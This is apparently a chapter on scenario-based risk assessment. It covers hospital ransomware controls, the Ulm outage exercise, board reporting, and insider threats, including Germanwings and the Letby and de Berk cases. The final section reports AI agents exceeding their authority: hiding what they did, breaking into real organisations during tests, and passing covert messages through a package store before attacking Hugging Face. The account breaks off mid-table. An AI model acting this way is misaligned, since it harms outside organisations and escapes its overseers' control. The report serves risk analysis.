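| Printed forms and patient lists on every ward | No working fallback, 0.8 to 0.3 | 0.0405 | £30,000 |

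The second proof of identity removes the most risk and costs the least, so the hospital should buy it first. The assessors then have to recalculate, because each control on a path reduces how much risk the others remove. Printed forms cost half as much as new backups and remove four-fifths as much risk, but once the second proof of identity is in place, only the backups would bring the worst outcome below the board's limit of 0.005 a year. They bring it down to 0.0048, compared with 0.0081 for the forms. All three controls together cost £110,000 a year and bring it down to 0.0018.

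The hospital has good reason to buy all three. A figure of 0.0048 is barely under the limit, and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of four. The second proof of identity may also prevent fewer intrusions than assumed in the table if gangs switch to another supplier. The backups and the forms help no matter how the gang gets in.

### Owners, test dates and triggers

The scenario needs one owner with authority over everyone who has to act. In this hospital, that is the chief operating officer, because the chief information officer can't order the wards to rehearse. Other people own the individual controls. For example, the head of purchasing has to write the second proof of identity into the scanner firm's contract, and the network manager has to move the backups. The chief operating officer signs to accept the remaining risk.

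Each control also needs a test date, and its owner should write down beforehand what counts as a pass. "Test backups in March" is too vague. A better entry would be "On a Saturday night in March, a technician with the everyday administrator password tries to delete the backups and can't. A colleague then restores the record to a clean server within 24 hours."

The trigger for reopening an assessment should be a result that would be unlikely if the estimate were right. With the second proof of identity in place, the assessors expect 0.1 intrusions a year. If they are right, the chance of an intrusion in any one year is about 10%, so a single intrusion is reason enough to reassess. For the new backups, they assume that one restoration in five fails. One failed test would not be surprising, but any given pair of consecutive tests would both fail only 4% of the time. If the true failure rate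 were still 0.9, both would fail 81% of the time, and a hospital that tests monthly would probably find out within two months. A trigger of one failure would find the fault sooner, but it would also reopen the assessment about every five months even if the estimate were right.

A single hospital or airport has few events to count, which is an argument for shared records, such as the public database of close encounters that US investigators have recommended.

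### What a test can prove

| Test | What people do | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | Managers talk through a scenario as an organiser reveals it | Whether they know who decides, whom to call and what to do first | Whether any equipment or procedure works |
| Live outage drill | Staff do their jobs without the systems they normally use | Whether the fallback works, how slow it is and what is missing | Whether an attacker could cause the outage |
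| Attack test | Specialists use a real attacker's methods on the organisation's systems | Whether a control stops or detects that attack | Whether patients would be safe if an attack succeeded |

A table-top exercise is cheap and suits people with little time. In *Scenario-Driven Assessment of Cyber Risk Perception at the Security Executive Level*, Parkin, Kuhn and Shaikh built one from real incidents, including WannaCry, the malware that disrupted British hospitals in 2017. Chief information officers and IT managers worked through three forty-minute rounds. In each round the attack was more severe and involved more details that an executive would not immediately know. Participants rated its impact on a national six-point scale, ranked the business risks they saw in it, and judged how far the state or private companies were responsible for dealing with it. Managers who rate the same attack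 very differently will probably also disagree about when to declare an emergency, and they can settle that in advance. But Parkin and colleagues set out to study perceptions, not whether participants handled later attacks any better.

Attack tests range from a scan for known weaknesses to a "red team" exercise, in which specialists act like real intruders. Threat intelligence, meaning information about which groups attack similar organisations and how, makes the test more relevant. At the imaginary hospital, testers who knew how these groups work would start with the scanner firm's password and try to reach the backups. Testers without that knowledge might spend the whole test on the hospital's website.

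In a factory or power station, a security test can itself be dangerous. Staves, Gouglidis and colleagues report in *Risk-Based Safety Scoping of Adversary-Centric Security Testing on Operational Technology* that heavy traffic from testing tools could slow an industrial network or lose data, and that some devices ran out of capacity or crashed. Some tools consistently put devices out of action, although most did not. If a device that controls a physical process crashes in a live plant, people can die. Testers can first try their tools on a separate rig to find out which are safe. But a rig is usually much smaller than the plant, so it can't show how large groups of devices would interact during an attack.

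With any of these methods, a failure is stronger evidence than a success. One failed restoration shows that the backups can fail, but ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in five, the hospital would need 14 successes in a row, which would take just over a year with monthly tests and 14 years with annual ones. It therefore makes sense to frequently test the parts of a scenario that are cheap to test, such as restoring one server, and to rehearse the whole scenario occasionally.

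### The exercise at Ulm

On 17 May 2022, the university hospital in Ulm, Germany, rehearsed losing all its computers to ransomware. Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues knew of no earlier exercise of this kind at a large German hospital (*Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken*, 2023).

Preparation took eight months. The organisers went through every department to find out which tasks depended on computers, then worked with staff on paper procedures and a plan for each unit. Almost no unit had a written plan for such an outage when they started:

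| Units | With a plan before | With a plan afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care and recovery | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Operating theatres | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Wards | 0 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Functional units | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Service departments, such as pharmacy and radiology | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Pfenninger and colleagues report overall shares of 1.7% before and 86.7% afterwards, but the counts in their table add up to 54 of 60 units afterwards, or 90%.

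The hospital already had a general emergency plan, but most departments needed arrangements that it didn't contain. An intensive care unit has to know each patient's treatment plan, for instance, while an ordinary ward has to get the right diet to each patient when the kitchen no longer receives online orders. The preparation also revealed several problems that affected the whole hospital:

- The sterilisation plant would stop, and surgeons can't operate safely without sterile instruments. Ulm signed a contract with a neighbouring hospital under which either would sterilise instruments for the other.
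- Scanners and laboratory machines would probably keep running to some extent, but staff would struggle to request scans or process the images. The hospital bought standalone computers and external drives.
- The digital telephones would fail. About 170 emergency phones would still work, because an outside company ran their network.
- One intensive care unit kept its prescriptions on a computer system, so the hospital decided that staff there should print them every day.

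The exercise ran from 2 p.m. to 5 p.m. and covered 72 hours of simulated time. The data centre, radiology, pharmacy and clinical chemistry departments rehearsed their own work, while the hospital's command team dealt with simulated messages from the emergency department, intensive care and elsewhere. Only one or two people in each area had helped to plan the exercise, and the rest came unprepared. Switching off the network would have endangered patients, so a second shift worked on paper alongside colleagues who carried on as normal.

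The exercise exposed faults that a review of the plans might have missed. Mobile reception was unreliable in parts of the buildings, and the closing video conference never took place because too many emergency phones had no internet access. The hospital had to improve the reception and has since bought new phones. The organisers concluded that departments should expect to manage only a quarter to a third of their normal work. The blood bank, which still worked mainly on paper, scored highest for resilience, and the data centre scored lowest.

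Participants then graded the exercise anonymously from 1 (very good) to 6 (inadequate), and the researchers converted the grades so that 1 became 100% and 6 became 0%. The exercise scored 85% for usefulness, 97% for support and 75% for information, but preparedness for an outage scored only 34%. That is an average grade of about 4.3, not the share of staff who felt prepared. The researchers report no survey from before the exercise, so the score could be low because the exercise showed staff problems they hadn't known about.

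A three-hour exercise can't show what happens when exhausted staff hand over to the next shift, or when the forms run out on the third day. Most departments took part only through messages to the command team, and administrative work such as rostering was left out because nobody had yet found a way to do it without computers. Pfenninger and colleagues considered the preparation even more important than the exercise, which fits their results, since the preparation produced the new plans and led to most of the purchases.

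### Reporting to the board

A board can lose sight of a threat again if managers merge the scenarios back into one line. The imaginary hospital's old quarterly report might have read:

> Cyber security: high, unchanged. Average control score: 82%. Actions complete: 14 of 16. Trend: improving.

The two unfinished actions could both concern the backups, and the directors would have no way of knowing. A better report lists the worst scenarios and any whose controls have failed a test or never had one:

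| Scenario and harm | Expected | Weakest control | Owner | Decision for the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware through the scanner firm; twenty days without the patient record | Once in 9 years (range 2 to 37) | Backups: never tested against an intruder | Chief operating officer | Approve £110,000 a year for three controls |
| Attack on the record system's supplier; two days without the record | Once in 10 years | Offline copy: three wards couldn't open it in June | Chief information officer | None; retest in September |
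| Standby generator fails in a power cut; intensive care has 30 minutes of battery power | Not estimated | Generator: never run at full load | Head of estates | Allow a full-load test in October |

A line underneath can give the number of other scenarios and confirm that all their controls have passed a test in the past year. The report contains no average or overall colour. The generator is on the list because it has not been tested, which is a reason for concern even though nobody has estimated how often it would fail. The directors can refuse the £110,000, but the minutes would then record that they had accepted a specific risk to patients.

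Directors elsewhere also lack this kind of information. NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026), which covers US companies, found gaps between how boards discuss risk and what they need to know about their organisation's resilience. In the UK, boards that follow the Corporate Governance Code now have a stronger reason to ask for test results. For reporting periods that begin on or after 1 January 2026, they must declare whether their material controls are effective, according to Ankura's *Fraud Risk And Failure To Prevent Fraud Through The Auditor’s Lens* (2026).

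### Risk reports and decisions in the UK government

The UK's National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, has reported for more than twenty years on whether departments use risk assessments to make decisions. *Managing risks to improve public services* (National Audit Office, 2004) found that only a quarter of the departments surveyed were confident that they had an overall view of their exposure to risk. The National Audit Office (2011) found that most departments had well-developed risk management processes but were less consistent in using them to make decisions.

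The National Audit Office's *Risk management in government* (2026) similarly finds that most of the recent progress has been in tools, frameworks and processes, and that organisations still vary widely in how far they use risk management to inform decisions. The government's guidance, *The Orange Book*, says that risk management must be an integral part of planning and decision-making.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Watchdog Urges Government to Embed Risk Management into Decision Making* (2026) gives the main figures from the auditors' report. The number of chief risk officers in government has more than doubled in ten years, but 58% of the risk professionals surveyed said they were typically brought in too late to shape decisions. Only 47% said their organisation's risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to accept, informed decisions. In June 2026, most departments reported that more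 than half of their principal risks were outside their stated tolerance.

Risk professionals may overrate the importance of their own advice, so the survey alone is weak evidence. But the auditors also found few major decisions that had changed because of that advice. The tolerance figure is more worrying, because if most of a department's principal risks are over the limit, the limit no longer helps anyone choose which to deal with first.

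The auditors' example of a known risk resembles the imaginary hospital's. The British Library had identified the danger from outside firms' growing access to its computer systems, but attackers got in before it made the changes it had planned. An owner who has to wait for a permanent control should put a temporary one in place. For instance, until the contract is changed, the hospital could switch on the scanner firm's account only during agreed visits.

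### How the work goes wrong

Scenarios go out of date when the organisation changes. At the Ulm hospital, the building control system was independent of the main network and would have kept working in an attack. The hospital intended to move it onto that network, and any plan that relied on its independence would then be wrong. Signs of an outdated scenario include the names of staff who have left, suppliers whose contracts have ended, and assumptions that nobody has confirmed for a year. A useful rule is that nobody may connect a new system until the owners of the affected scenarios have checked them.

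When a control exists only on paper, the register usually lists a policy where there should be a test result. Ulm's staff had instructions to keep the emergency phones charged and the list of numbers printed, but these didn't help where the phones had no reception. Tests that never fail are another warning sign, since they may be too easy.

A specific scenario can also stay on a register for years without leading to a full plan. Severe space weather, in which solar activity disrupts power, aviation and satellites, has been on the UK's National Risk Register since 2011, and the government puts its likelihood at 5 to 25% over five years. According to Professional Security's *Resilience to severe space weather*, auditors found that the government had still not defined what businesses and citizens should do in such an emergency, and recommended an exercise within three years.

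Staff may also concentrate on the written scenarios and stop looking for anything else. To check, the hospital can count how many of the past year's serious incidents and near misses match no scenario. If most match none, the assessors have probably written the wrong scenarios. A yearly exercise on an event that isn't on the list also helps, because staff practise the general skills that all-hazards planning relies on.

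Long lists of scenarios fail because nobody has time to maintain them. Suppose each scenario has four controls, each control takes half a day a year to test, and each scenario takes a day a year to review. Sixty scenarios would then take 180 working days a year, while twelve would take 36. The first sign of trouble is a growing number of overdue tests. If more than about a tenth of tests are overdue, the assessors should merge or retire some scenarios before adding any.

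### Evidence that it reduces harm

To show that scenario-level assessment reduces harm, a study would have to compare deaths, injuries or days of lost service in organisations that use it and organisations that don't. None of the research on exercises and tests described here measured these outcomes. Pfenninger and colleagues counted plans and collected participants' grades, Parkin and colleagues recorded executives' perceptions, and Staves and colleagues asked industry experts to judge their framework. The Israeli hospital study came closer because inspectors scored readiness, but better procedures on paper did not always go with better readiness. An increase in the number of plans, like Ulm's, is therefore weak evidence that patients are safer.

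Outcome studies are difficult because the worst events are rare. If a hospital has a serious outage once in 20 years on average, and scenario-level assessment halves that rate, then by a standard calculation researchers would need about 1,800 hospital-years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 180 hospitals using the method and 180 not using it, all followed for five years. Comparing the same hospitals before and after they adopt the method would need less data but could easily mislead, because hospitals often start this work after a bad year and the next year would probably be better anyway.

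The evidence that testing a scenario finds faults is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces harm. At Ulm, for example, the organisers could see whether the phones had reception. The case for scenario-level assessment assumes that removing enough such faults will make harm less likely, which is reasonable but unproven.

Hospitals can get closer to measuring harm without waiting for an attack. They could time how long an urgent blood result takes to reach intensive care in a paper-only drill, then repeat the drill without warning a year later. If the time hasn't fallen, the new plans probably haven't made those patients any safer.

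## When the threat comes from trusted staff

The imaginary hospital chose its new controls to stop an outside gang. A second proof of identity stops criminals who have only a stolen password, but not the hospital's own network manager, who has the password, the second proof and an ordinary reason to be logged in on a Saturday night.

An insider is a person with authorised access who causes harm, deliberately or not. *Waking up to The Insider as a Safety-Critical Threat* (Dickie and Meeks, 2017) argues that engineers rarely consider insiders when they design for safety, and that organisations often leave them out of risk management entirely. Yet nurses have murdered patients and pilots have deliberately crashed airliners often enough for both to count as known, recurring threats.

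### What authorised access does to controls

If an outsider has to get past three independent controls that each fail one time in ten, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Someone with legitimate access past the first two controls only has to get past the third, so one attempt in ten succeeds.

Insiders try far less often than outsiders but may pose as much risk. Suppose outsiders try ten times a year and succeed once in 1,000 attempts, while an insider tries once in ten years and succeeds once in ten attempts. Each group then succeeds about once a century. The security team would see 100 outside attempts for every inside one, and might well spend its money on the first control. Making that control ten times more reliable would cut the outsiders' successes to about once in 1,000 years but leave the insider's success rate unchanged.

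The same thing happens in the hospital's ransomware scenario. With all three new controls, the assessors put the worst outcome at 0.0018 a year (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3). Suppose that a network manager with a grievance would attack the same systems once in 100 years. The network manager's own team watches the logs, and the network manager holds the new backup account, so neither control counts. Only the paper fallback remains, and it fails three times in ten:

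0.01 × 1 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.003 a year

The insider is one-tenth as likely as the gang to start an attack, but is now the larger risk. One person, like one password, can be a shared cause of failure for several controls. The same is true of any other holder of valid credentials, such as a contractor or an AI agent. Adding a backup copy that no single person can delete would lower the figure to 0.0006, if that copy failed one time in five.

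An insider may also have read the assessment. If nobody watches the logs on one night in ten, an outsider who picks a night at random has a one in ten chance of finding them unwatched, while an insider who has seen the rota can simply choose such a night. An insider who knows that the trigger is three unexplained events in a month can stop at two. Organisations can limit knowledge of the thresholds to a small group and vary the times of checks. But they can't keep the whole scenario secret, because staff need to know about it to recognise it when it begins.

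Colleagues may not want to recognise a threat from trusted staff. A team can discuss a ransomware gang without accusing anyone in the room, but a scenario about "a nurse on the night shift" describes people they know and like. These scenarios are easier to write if they describe a role rather than a particular person, and easier still before anyone is under suspicion.

### Assessing risk by role

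The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises organisations on security, has a role-based method for assessing insider risk. According to its *Role-based Protective Security Risk Assessment Guidance* (2023), many strategic risk registers have a single entry for insider risk, without the detail needed to manage it. The guidance defines an insider as anyone who has, or used to have, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. This includes former staff, who may still know passwords, and all current employees, including those who pose no threat.

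Assessors first list the organisation's critical assets. Then, with people from each department, they work through five types of insider act: unauthorised disclosure, corruption of a process, giving access to a third party, physical sabotage and electronic sabotage. They score each specific act from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, write down the assumptions behind each score, and note which roles could carry it out. NPSA tells organisations to review the results at least once a year, and sooner after a major incident or a change in the threat.

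NPSA's *Illustrative Role-based Risk Assessment case study in a Small Medium Enterprise* applies the method to a fictional manufacturer with about 500 people. Recent redundancies have left production staff resentful, and competitors are trying to recruit from the sales and research teams. These are some of the entries:

| Insider act | Likelihood | Impact | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee damages the production line | 4 | 4 | 1 |
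| An employee gives a competitor a computer password | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| An employee damages the new robotic arm | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| An employee lets in a stranger, who damages the production line | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| An employee sells staff records | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| An HR employee invents a colleague and collects the wages | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The damage to the line is the same whether an employee or a stranger does it, and so is the impact score. The likelihood falls from 4 for an employee, who can walk up to the machinery at any time, to 1 for a stranger, who would have to come outside working hours to avoid being seen. The payroll fraud scores low because a senior colleague has to authorise each new record, so it would take two dishonest people.

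Recording the assumptions is the most useful part of the method. A reader can see that the sabotage score of 4 depends on the resentment, the lack of any access control and parts the company would have to build from scratch, and can lower the score when one of those changes.

The case also has some of the faults of risk matrices. Damage to the robotic arm, which a worker could replace, ranks above the sale of staff records, although the sale has the highest impact score in the case and the larger product (8 against 4). Two acts involving the theft of spare parts have no priority. Violence gets one line, which describes it as unlikely and gives no score or scenario.

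The list of roles for sabotage is too broad to narrow the search much, since it covers potentially all staff, along with visitors, contractors and suppliers. The asset register is more useful because it shows that only one engineer knows how to maintain the old line. The engineering team also controls the store of spare parts. That engineer could do the most damage and is also the person the company would call to repair it. NPSA suggests a pass system for the factory floor, which would keep strangers out and record who was there but would still admit the resentful production staff and the engineer.

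### Following the process or the person

Another way to find insider scenarios is to examine each step of a work process. In *Insider Threat Identification by Process Analysis* (2014), Bishop, Conboy and colleagues describe a process formally, step by step, and then look for ways the people who carry it out could compromise it. A hospital could do this for insulin, which is dangerous to a patient who doesn't need it. A doctor prescribes a dose, a nurse takes the vial from the fridge and draws it up, a second nurse checks it, and the first gives it and signs the chart. The second nurse's check applies only to insulin that someone has prescribed, so it wouldn't stop a nurse who takes a vial without a prescription.

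A role-based assessment might have recorded only that nurses have access to insulin. The process map shows where the check is missing, but mapping takes longer and covers only harm done through the mapped processes.

A third method models the insider's choices. Suppose the invented employee would bring in £20,000, and the HR employee values the loss of job and liberty at £100,000. With a 30% chance of being caught, the fraud is worth −£16,000 to the HR employee (0.7 × 20,000 − 0.3 × 100,000). If the chance falls to 10%, the fraud is worth £8,000. More frequent audits might therefore prevent the fraud, even if each audit is no better at finding it.

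The calculation applies to people who want money and fear punishment. It also has to allow for them switching methods, since an employee who can't get past the payroll check may claim false overtime instead. It doesn't help with someone who doesn't care about being caught or who expects to die.

### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf waited until the captain left the cockpit, then set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain could not get back in. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps about ten minutes later, killing all 150 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in March 2016 and concluded that the co-pilot had acted deliberately.

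Airlines had reinforced their cockpit doors after the hijackings of 11 September 2001. Cabin crew could enter an emergency code if the pilots were incapacitated, but someone inside could override it, so that a hijacker could not get in by forcing an attendant to reveal the code. The designers had assumed that the people inside the cockpit were the ones who needed protection. Once the co-pilot was alone there, the door also kept out the other pilot, who was the best remaining control.

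The threat was already known. In November 2013, 16 months before the Germanwings crash, the captain of a Mozambique Airlines flight locked out his co-pilot and flew the aircraft into the ground in Namibia, killing 33 people. EgyptAir flight 990 crashed in 1999 with 217 people on board. American investigators attributed the crash to a co-pilot's control inputs, although Egypt rejected that finding. An assessor who knew of these cases in 2014 could have described the Germanwings scenario almost step by step.

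Medical checks were meant to stop unfit pilots from flying, but they relied largely on what pilots disclosed. The co-pilot had suffered from depression in 2008 and 2009, and symptoms returned in December 2014. He saw several doctors, one of whom recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. Neither he nor the doctors told the airline or the aviation authority. The BEA pointed to his fear of losing his licence and to unclear German rules on when a doctor may break confidentiality.

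An earlier warning sign was also missed. On the flight to Barcelona that morning, the co-pilot had briefly selected an altitude of 100 feet while the captain was out of the cockpit. Nothing looked wrong because the aircraft was already descending on a controller's instructions, and investigators found the selection only later in the recorded data.

Three days after the crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep two people in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant would take the empty place. The attendant would only need to open the door, not fly the aircraft or overpower anyone. In 2016 EASA relaxed the recommendation and let airlines decide from their own risk assessments, and in 2017 the Lufthansa group, which owned Germanwings, dropped the rule.

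The argument for dropping the two-person cockpit rule was that changing places kept the door open longer and gave more people routine access to the cockpit, which could help a hijacker or a dangerous member of the cabin crew. These are real risks, but pilots have deliberately crashed only a handful of airliners in hundreds of millions of flights, so no airline could tell from its own record which danger was greater, and different airlines could reasonably reach different answers.

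Later European rules require an airline to assess pilots psychologically before they start flying for it and to give them access to a support programme. A pilot who expects help and a way back to work has less reason to hide an illness. Such support probably does more than a guard in the cockpit for pilots who are ill and frightened, though it still depends on them coming forward.

### The Countess of Chester Hospital

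English hospitals also had a documented precedent. In 1991 the nurse Beverley Allitt murdered four infants, attempted to murder three others and seriously injured six more (Thirlwall Inquiry, *Transcript of Legal representatives of Core Participants Opening Statements 12 September 2024*, 2024). An inquiry under Sir Cecil Clothier followed. Its main recommendation was that everyone caring for children should be more aware that unexplained events might have a malevolent cause.

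More than twenty years later, doctors at the Countess of Chester Hospital in northern England began to suspect Lucy Letby, a nurse on the neonatal unit. Juries convicted her at trials in 2023 and 2024. BBC's *Lucy Letby public inquiry report further delayed* reports that she is serving 15 whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others between June 2015 and June 2016. The courts have rejected her appeals, according to Patient Safety Learning. Axadle's *Inquiry finds some of Letby’s murders could have been prevented* reports that she maintains her innocence and that in September 2026 the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which examines possible miscarriages of justice, was considering an application from her lawyers.

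Lady Justice Thirlwall's public inquiry published its findings on 15 September 2026. It examined how the hospital handled the suspicion and did not address the question of guilt. Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report*, a legal summary, describes witnesses who had been unable to imagine a colleague deliberately causing harm. The inquiry concluded that "NHS England cannot operate on the basis that harm is unthinkable."

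The five questions for finding unmanaged threats give a bleak result here:

- There was no scenario for deliberate harm, and the risk register had no entry about the deaths until July 2016, a year after the problem became apparent. That entry scored the risk to the hospital's reputation above the risk to patients.
- There was no protocol for a suspicion of deliberate harm, so there was nothing to test.
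- The chief executive was also the executive lead for safeguarding, which is the work of protecting children and vulnerable adults from abuse. The threat therefore had an owner with full authority, who later accepted that the hospital should have told the police and the council officer responsible for such allegations.
- No number of deaths obliged anyone to act. The board didn't routinely receive information about neonatal deaths.

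Managers waited for proof instead. Mondaq's *Learnings For Local Government From The Thirlwall Inquiry* describes how people repeatedly answered the doctors' concerns by saying there was no evidence against any individual, and that Letby's hours or her sicker patients could explain the pattern. Those explanations were possible, but the hospital needed to test them, and it only monitored the unit and waited for further incidents. None of the reviews it did commission addressed whether someone was harming babies, according to LBC's *Three babies murdered by Lucy Letby could have been saved*. A safeguarding referral would have brought in people from outside the hospital who could look at the events together, a step also missing from the reviews of close encounters over Washington.

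The hospital moved Letby to office work in July 2016 but did not call in the police until May 2017. Staff had also feared disciplinary action if they raised concerns, according to the head of England's health safety investigation body, quoted in *Response to the publication of the Thirlwall Inquiry report* (Taylor, 2026).

Several of the inquiry's 17 recommendations are controls against staff who are allowed to be in the room. Cameras in the cots would let parents watch their babies, so people who don't work for the hospital would do some of the monitoring. Electronic locks would record who opened the insulin store. A nurse on duty could still open it, so the locks would be useful mainly for the record they keep. Cameras are also limited, because a harmful injection can look the same on film as a proper one.

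### The dispute over the convictions

In February 2025, an international panel of 14 specialists chaired by Shoo Lee, a Canadian neonatologist, said it had found no medical evidence of deliberate harm, and attributed the deaths and collapses to natural causes or poor care. The prosecution's experts had relied on a 1989 paper Lee co-wrote about air in babies' blood vessels, and he said they had misapplied it. The prosecution's lead medical expert, Dewi Evans, has defended his conclusions. Statisticians have criticised a chart that showed Letby on duty at every one of about two dozen suspicious events, because it left out other events on the unit. Prosecutors reply that the case rested on much more than her presence. Two juries and the Court of Appeal also heard the case in more detail than most critics have.

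Some of the inquiry's conclusions depend on whether Letby is guilty. According to press accounts, earlier action would have prevented three deaths (LBC) or at least two (Eastern Eye's *Letby deaths could have been prevented, inquiry finds; minister 'profoundly sorry'*), and both figures assume that she was killing babies. Thirlwall said during the hearings that the failure of safeguarding would stand whatever the review commission decided, and she seems right. The delay left babies in danger if Letby is guilty, and if she is innocent, a prompt investigation might have cleared her and found the real causes of the deaths while the evidence was fresh.

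### How a cluster of deaths can mislead

Wrongly accusing a member of staff can also do severe harm. In 2003 a Dutch court sentenced Lucia de Berk, a nurse in The Hague, to life imprisonment, and in 2004 an appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempted murders. The first court had heard that the chance of her being on duty at so many incidents by coincidence was one in 342 million. She spent more than six years in prison. After the Supreme Court reopened the case, new medical experts found that the deaths could have been natural, and a court acquitted her in 2010.

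One mistake was to multiply the probabilities from three different wards. A nurse with an average record, and so a probability of one half on each ward, would reach one in 1,024 after ten wards (0.5¹⁰) and would look more suspicious with every change of job. Statisticians who later allowed for the differences between nurses' working patterns put the chance of a record like de Berk's at a few per cent. In a 2006 book that helped to reopen the case, the philosopher of science Ton Derksen pointed out that the ward had had slightly more deaths in the years before she arrived than while she worked there.

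The choice of which deaths to call suspicious can produce the same illusion. Suppose 30 babies die on a unit and one nurse works 40% of the shifts. By chance, she would be on duty for about 12 of the deaths. If reviewers know the rota and examine those 12 more closely, they may label them suspicious and the other 18 natural. A chart would then show her present at every suspicious death.

Even when deaths are counted fairly, the number of nurses matters. Suppose a country has 300,000 nurses, and each year one innocent nurse in 10,000 has an alarming run of deaths by chance. That makes 30 innocent nurses a year. If one nurse a year really is killing patients and shows the same pattern, only one in 31 nurses with such a cluster, or about 3%, is a murderer. Other evidence can raise that probability a great deal.

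### Testing a suspicion fairly

A 3% chance that a nurse is guilty is enough to justify protecting patients, though far too low for a conviction. If a guilty nurse had a 50% chance of attacking again before an investigation ended, leaving the suspect on the ward would carry a 1.6% chance of another attack. A hospital would stop using an incubator that posed the same risk. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Recommendations* sets a similarly low threshold for action. It asks for a protocol by March 2027 that would require managers to act at once on any concern raised in good faith, whether or not they believed it and even if the person raising it was unsure. Managers could drop a concern only if it was obviously irrational or malicious, and they would have to record that judgement.

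With a threshold this low, most of the staff whom hospitals move to other work may be innocent, as 30 of the 31 would be in the example. Nurses who care for the sickest patients would face the most suspicion, because more of their patients die. The first step therefore has to do as little damage as possible. A hospital can keep the person on full pay, tell only those who need to know, state in writing that it has reached no conclusion, and set a date for the next decision. Without these protections, colleagues may hesitate to report a suspicion for fear of harming an innocent person.

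The investigation needs its own protections. The Royal Statistical Society's *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022), which draws on the de Berk case, advises investigators to consider other explanations for a cluster and to guard against bias when selecting and judging evidence. A hospital can do this by defining an unexpected death or collapse in advance and counting every case, whoever was on duty. Doctors from elsewhere can classify each case from the medical notes, with staff names removed. Someone should be assigned to look for an innocent cause, such as an infection, a staff shortage or an increase in very premature babies. The inquiry also wants the government to consider an independent panel of experts that could investigate emerging concerns quickly, which would shorten the wait for patients and suspects.

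If the deaths stop after a suspected nurse leaves the ward, managers should also be careful about treating that as confirmation, because a hospital in that position often changes several things at once. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *The Report* dates the downgrade of the Countess of Chester's neonatal unit to early July 2016, the same month in which the hospital moved Letby. A unit that takes fewer of the sickest babies will have fewer deaths whoever is on duty, so a fall in deaths after that date can't by itself show which change caused it.

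## When an AI system is the source of the threat

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, for instance by running programs or sending requests over a network, as well as producing text. Like a trusted employee, it has authorised access, but it is harder to assess. It generates much of the evidence about its own conduct, whereas someone investigating a cluster of deaths on a ward can work from notes that many people wrote. It may also recognise when someone is testing it, many copies of it can act together, and each new version can make the last assessment out of date.

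### Agents that exceed their authority

METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of AI agents, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. By June 2026, it listed 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and tried to hide what it had done. The catalogue doesn't show how often agents do this, because METR chose the most interesting cases from its own tests and otherwise relied mainly on what companies had published. Anthropic's reports on its models supplied 21 of the 44 cases, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more.

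More serious cases followed that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). By September it had found a fourth case (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026). Meta has also said that its systems hacked into places they shouldn't have (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

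The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in its own cyber tests, spread across 10 of 122 runs. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) describes them as unauthorised actions on the live internet. They occurred in 8% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%. This rate is more useful than a list of incidents because it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong, but it applies only to those tasks and that test environment.

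Agents that exceed their authority are therefore a known, recurring threat, but sources disagree on how often it happens. Cross counts five cases across the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, puts the number of security incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic in the tens of thousands. These figures can all be right if they count different things. Developers have no agreed definition of an incident, just as the FAA had no definition of "too close" over Washington.

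The allegations against OpenAI are unproven. Its spokesperson told NPR that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That objection may be fair, but it also confirms that the threat recurs.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It ran the agents in isolated computing environments called sandboxes and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a shared internal store. The agents found that they could also use the store to leave each other messages.

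METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. They reached the internet through weaknesses in the store, used login details that others had accidentally exposed, and took over part of Hugging Face's production systems. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

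There had been warnings for two months:

| 2026 | What staff could have seen | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave each other notes in the store. By 26 May some have reached the internet without permission, and an internal team notices | The leaders of incident response still don't know about the message board in July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and find the message board | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
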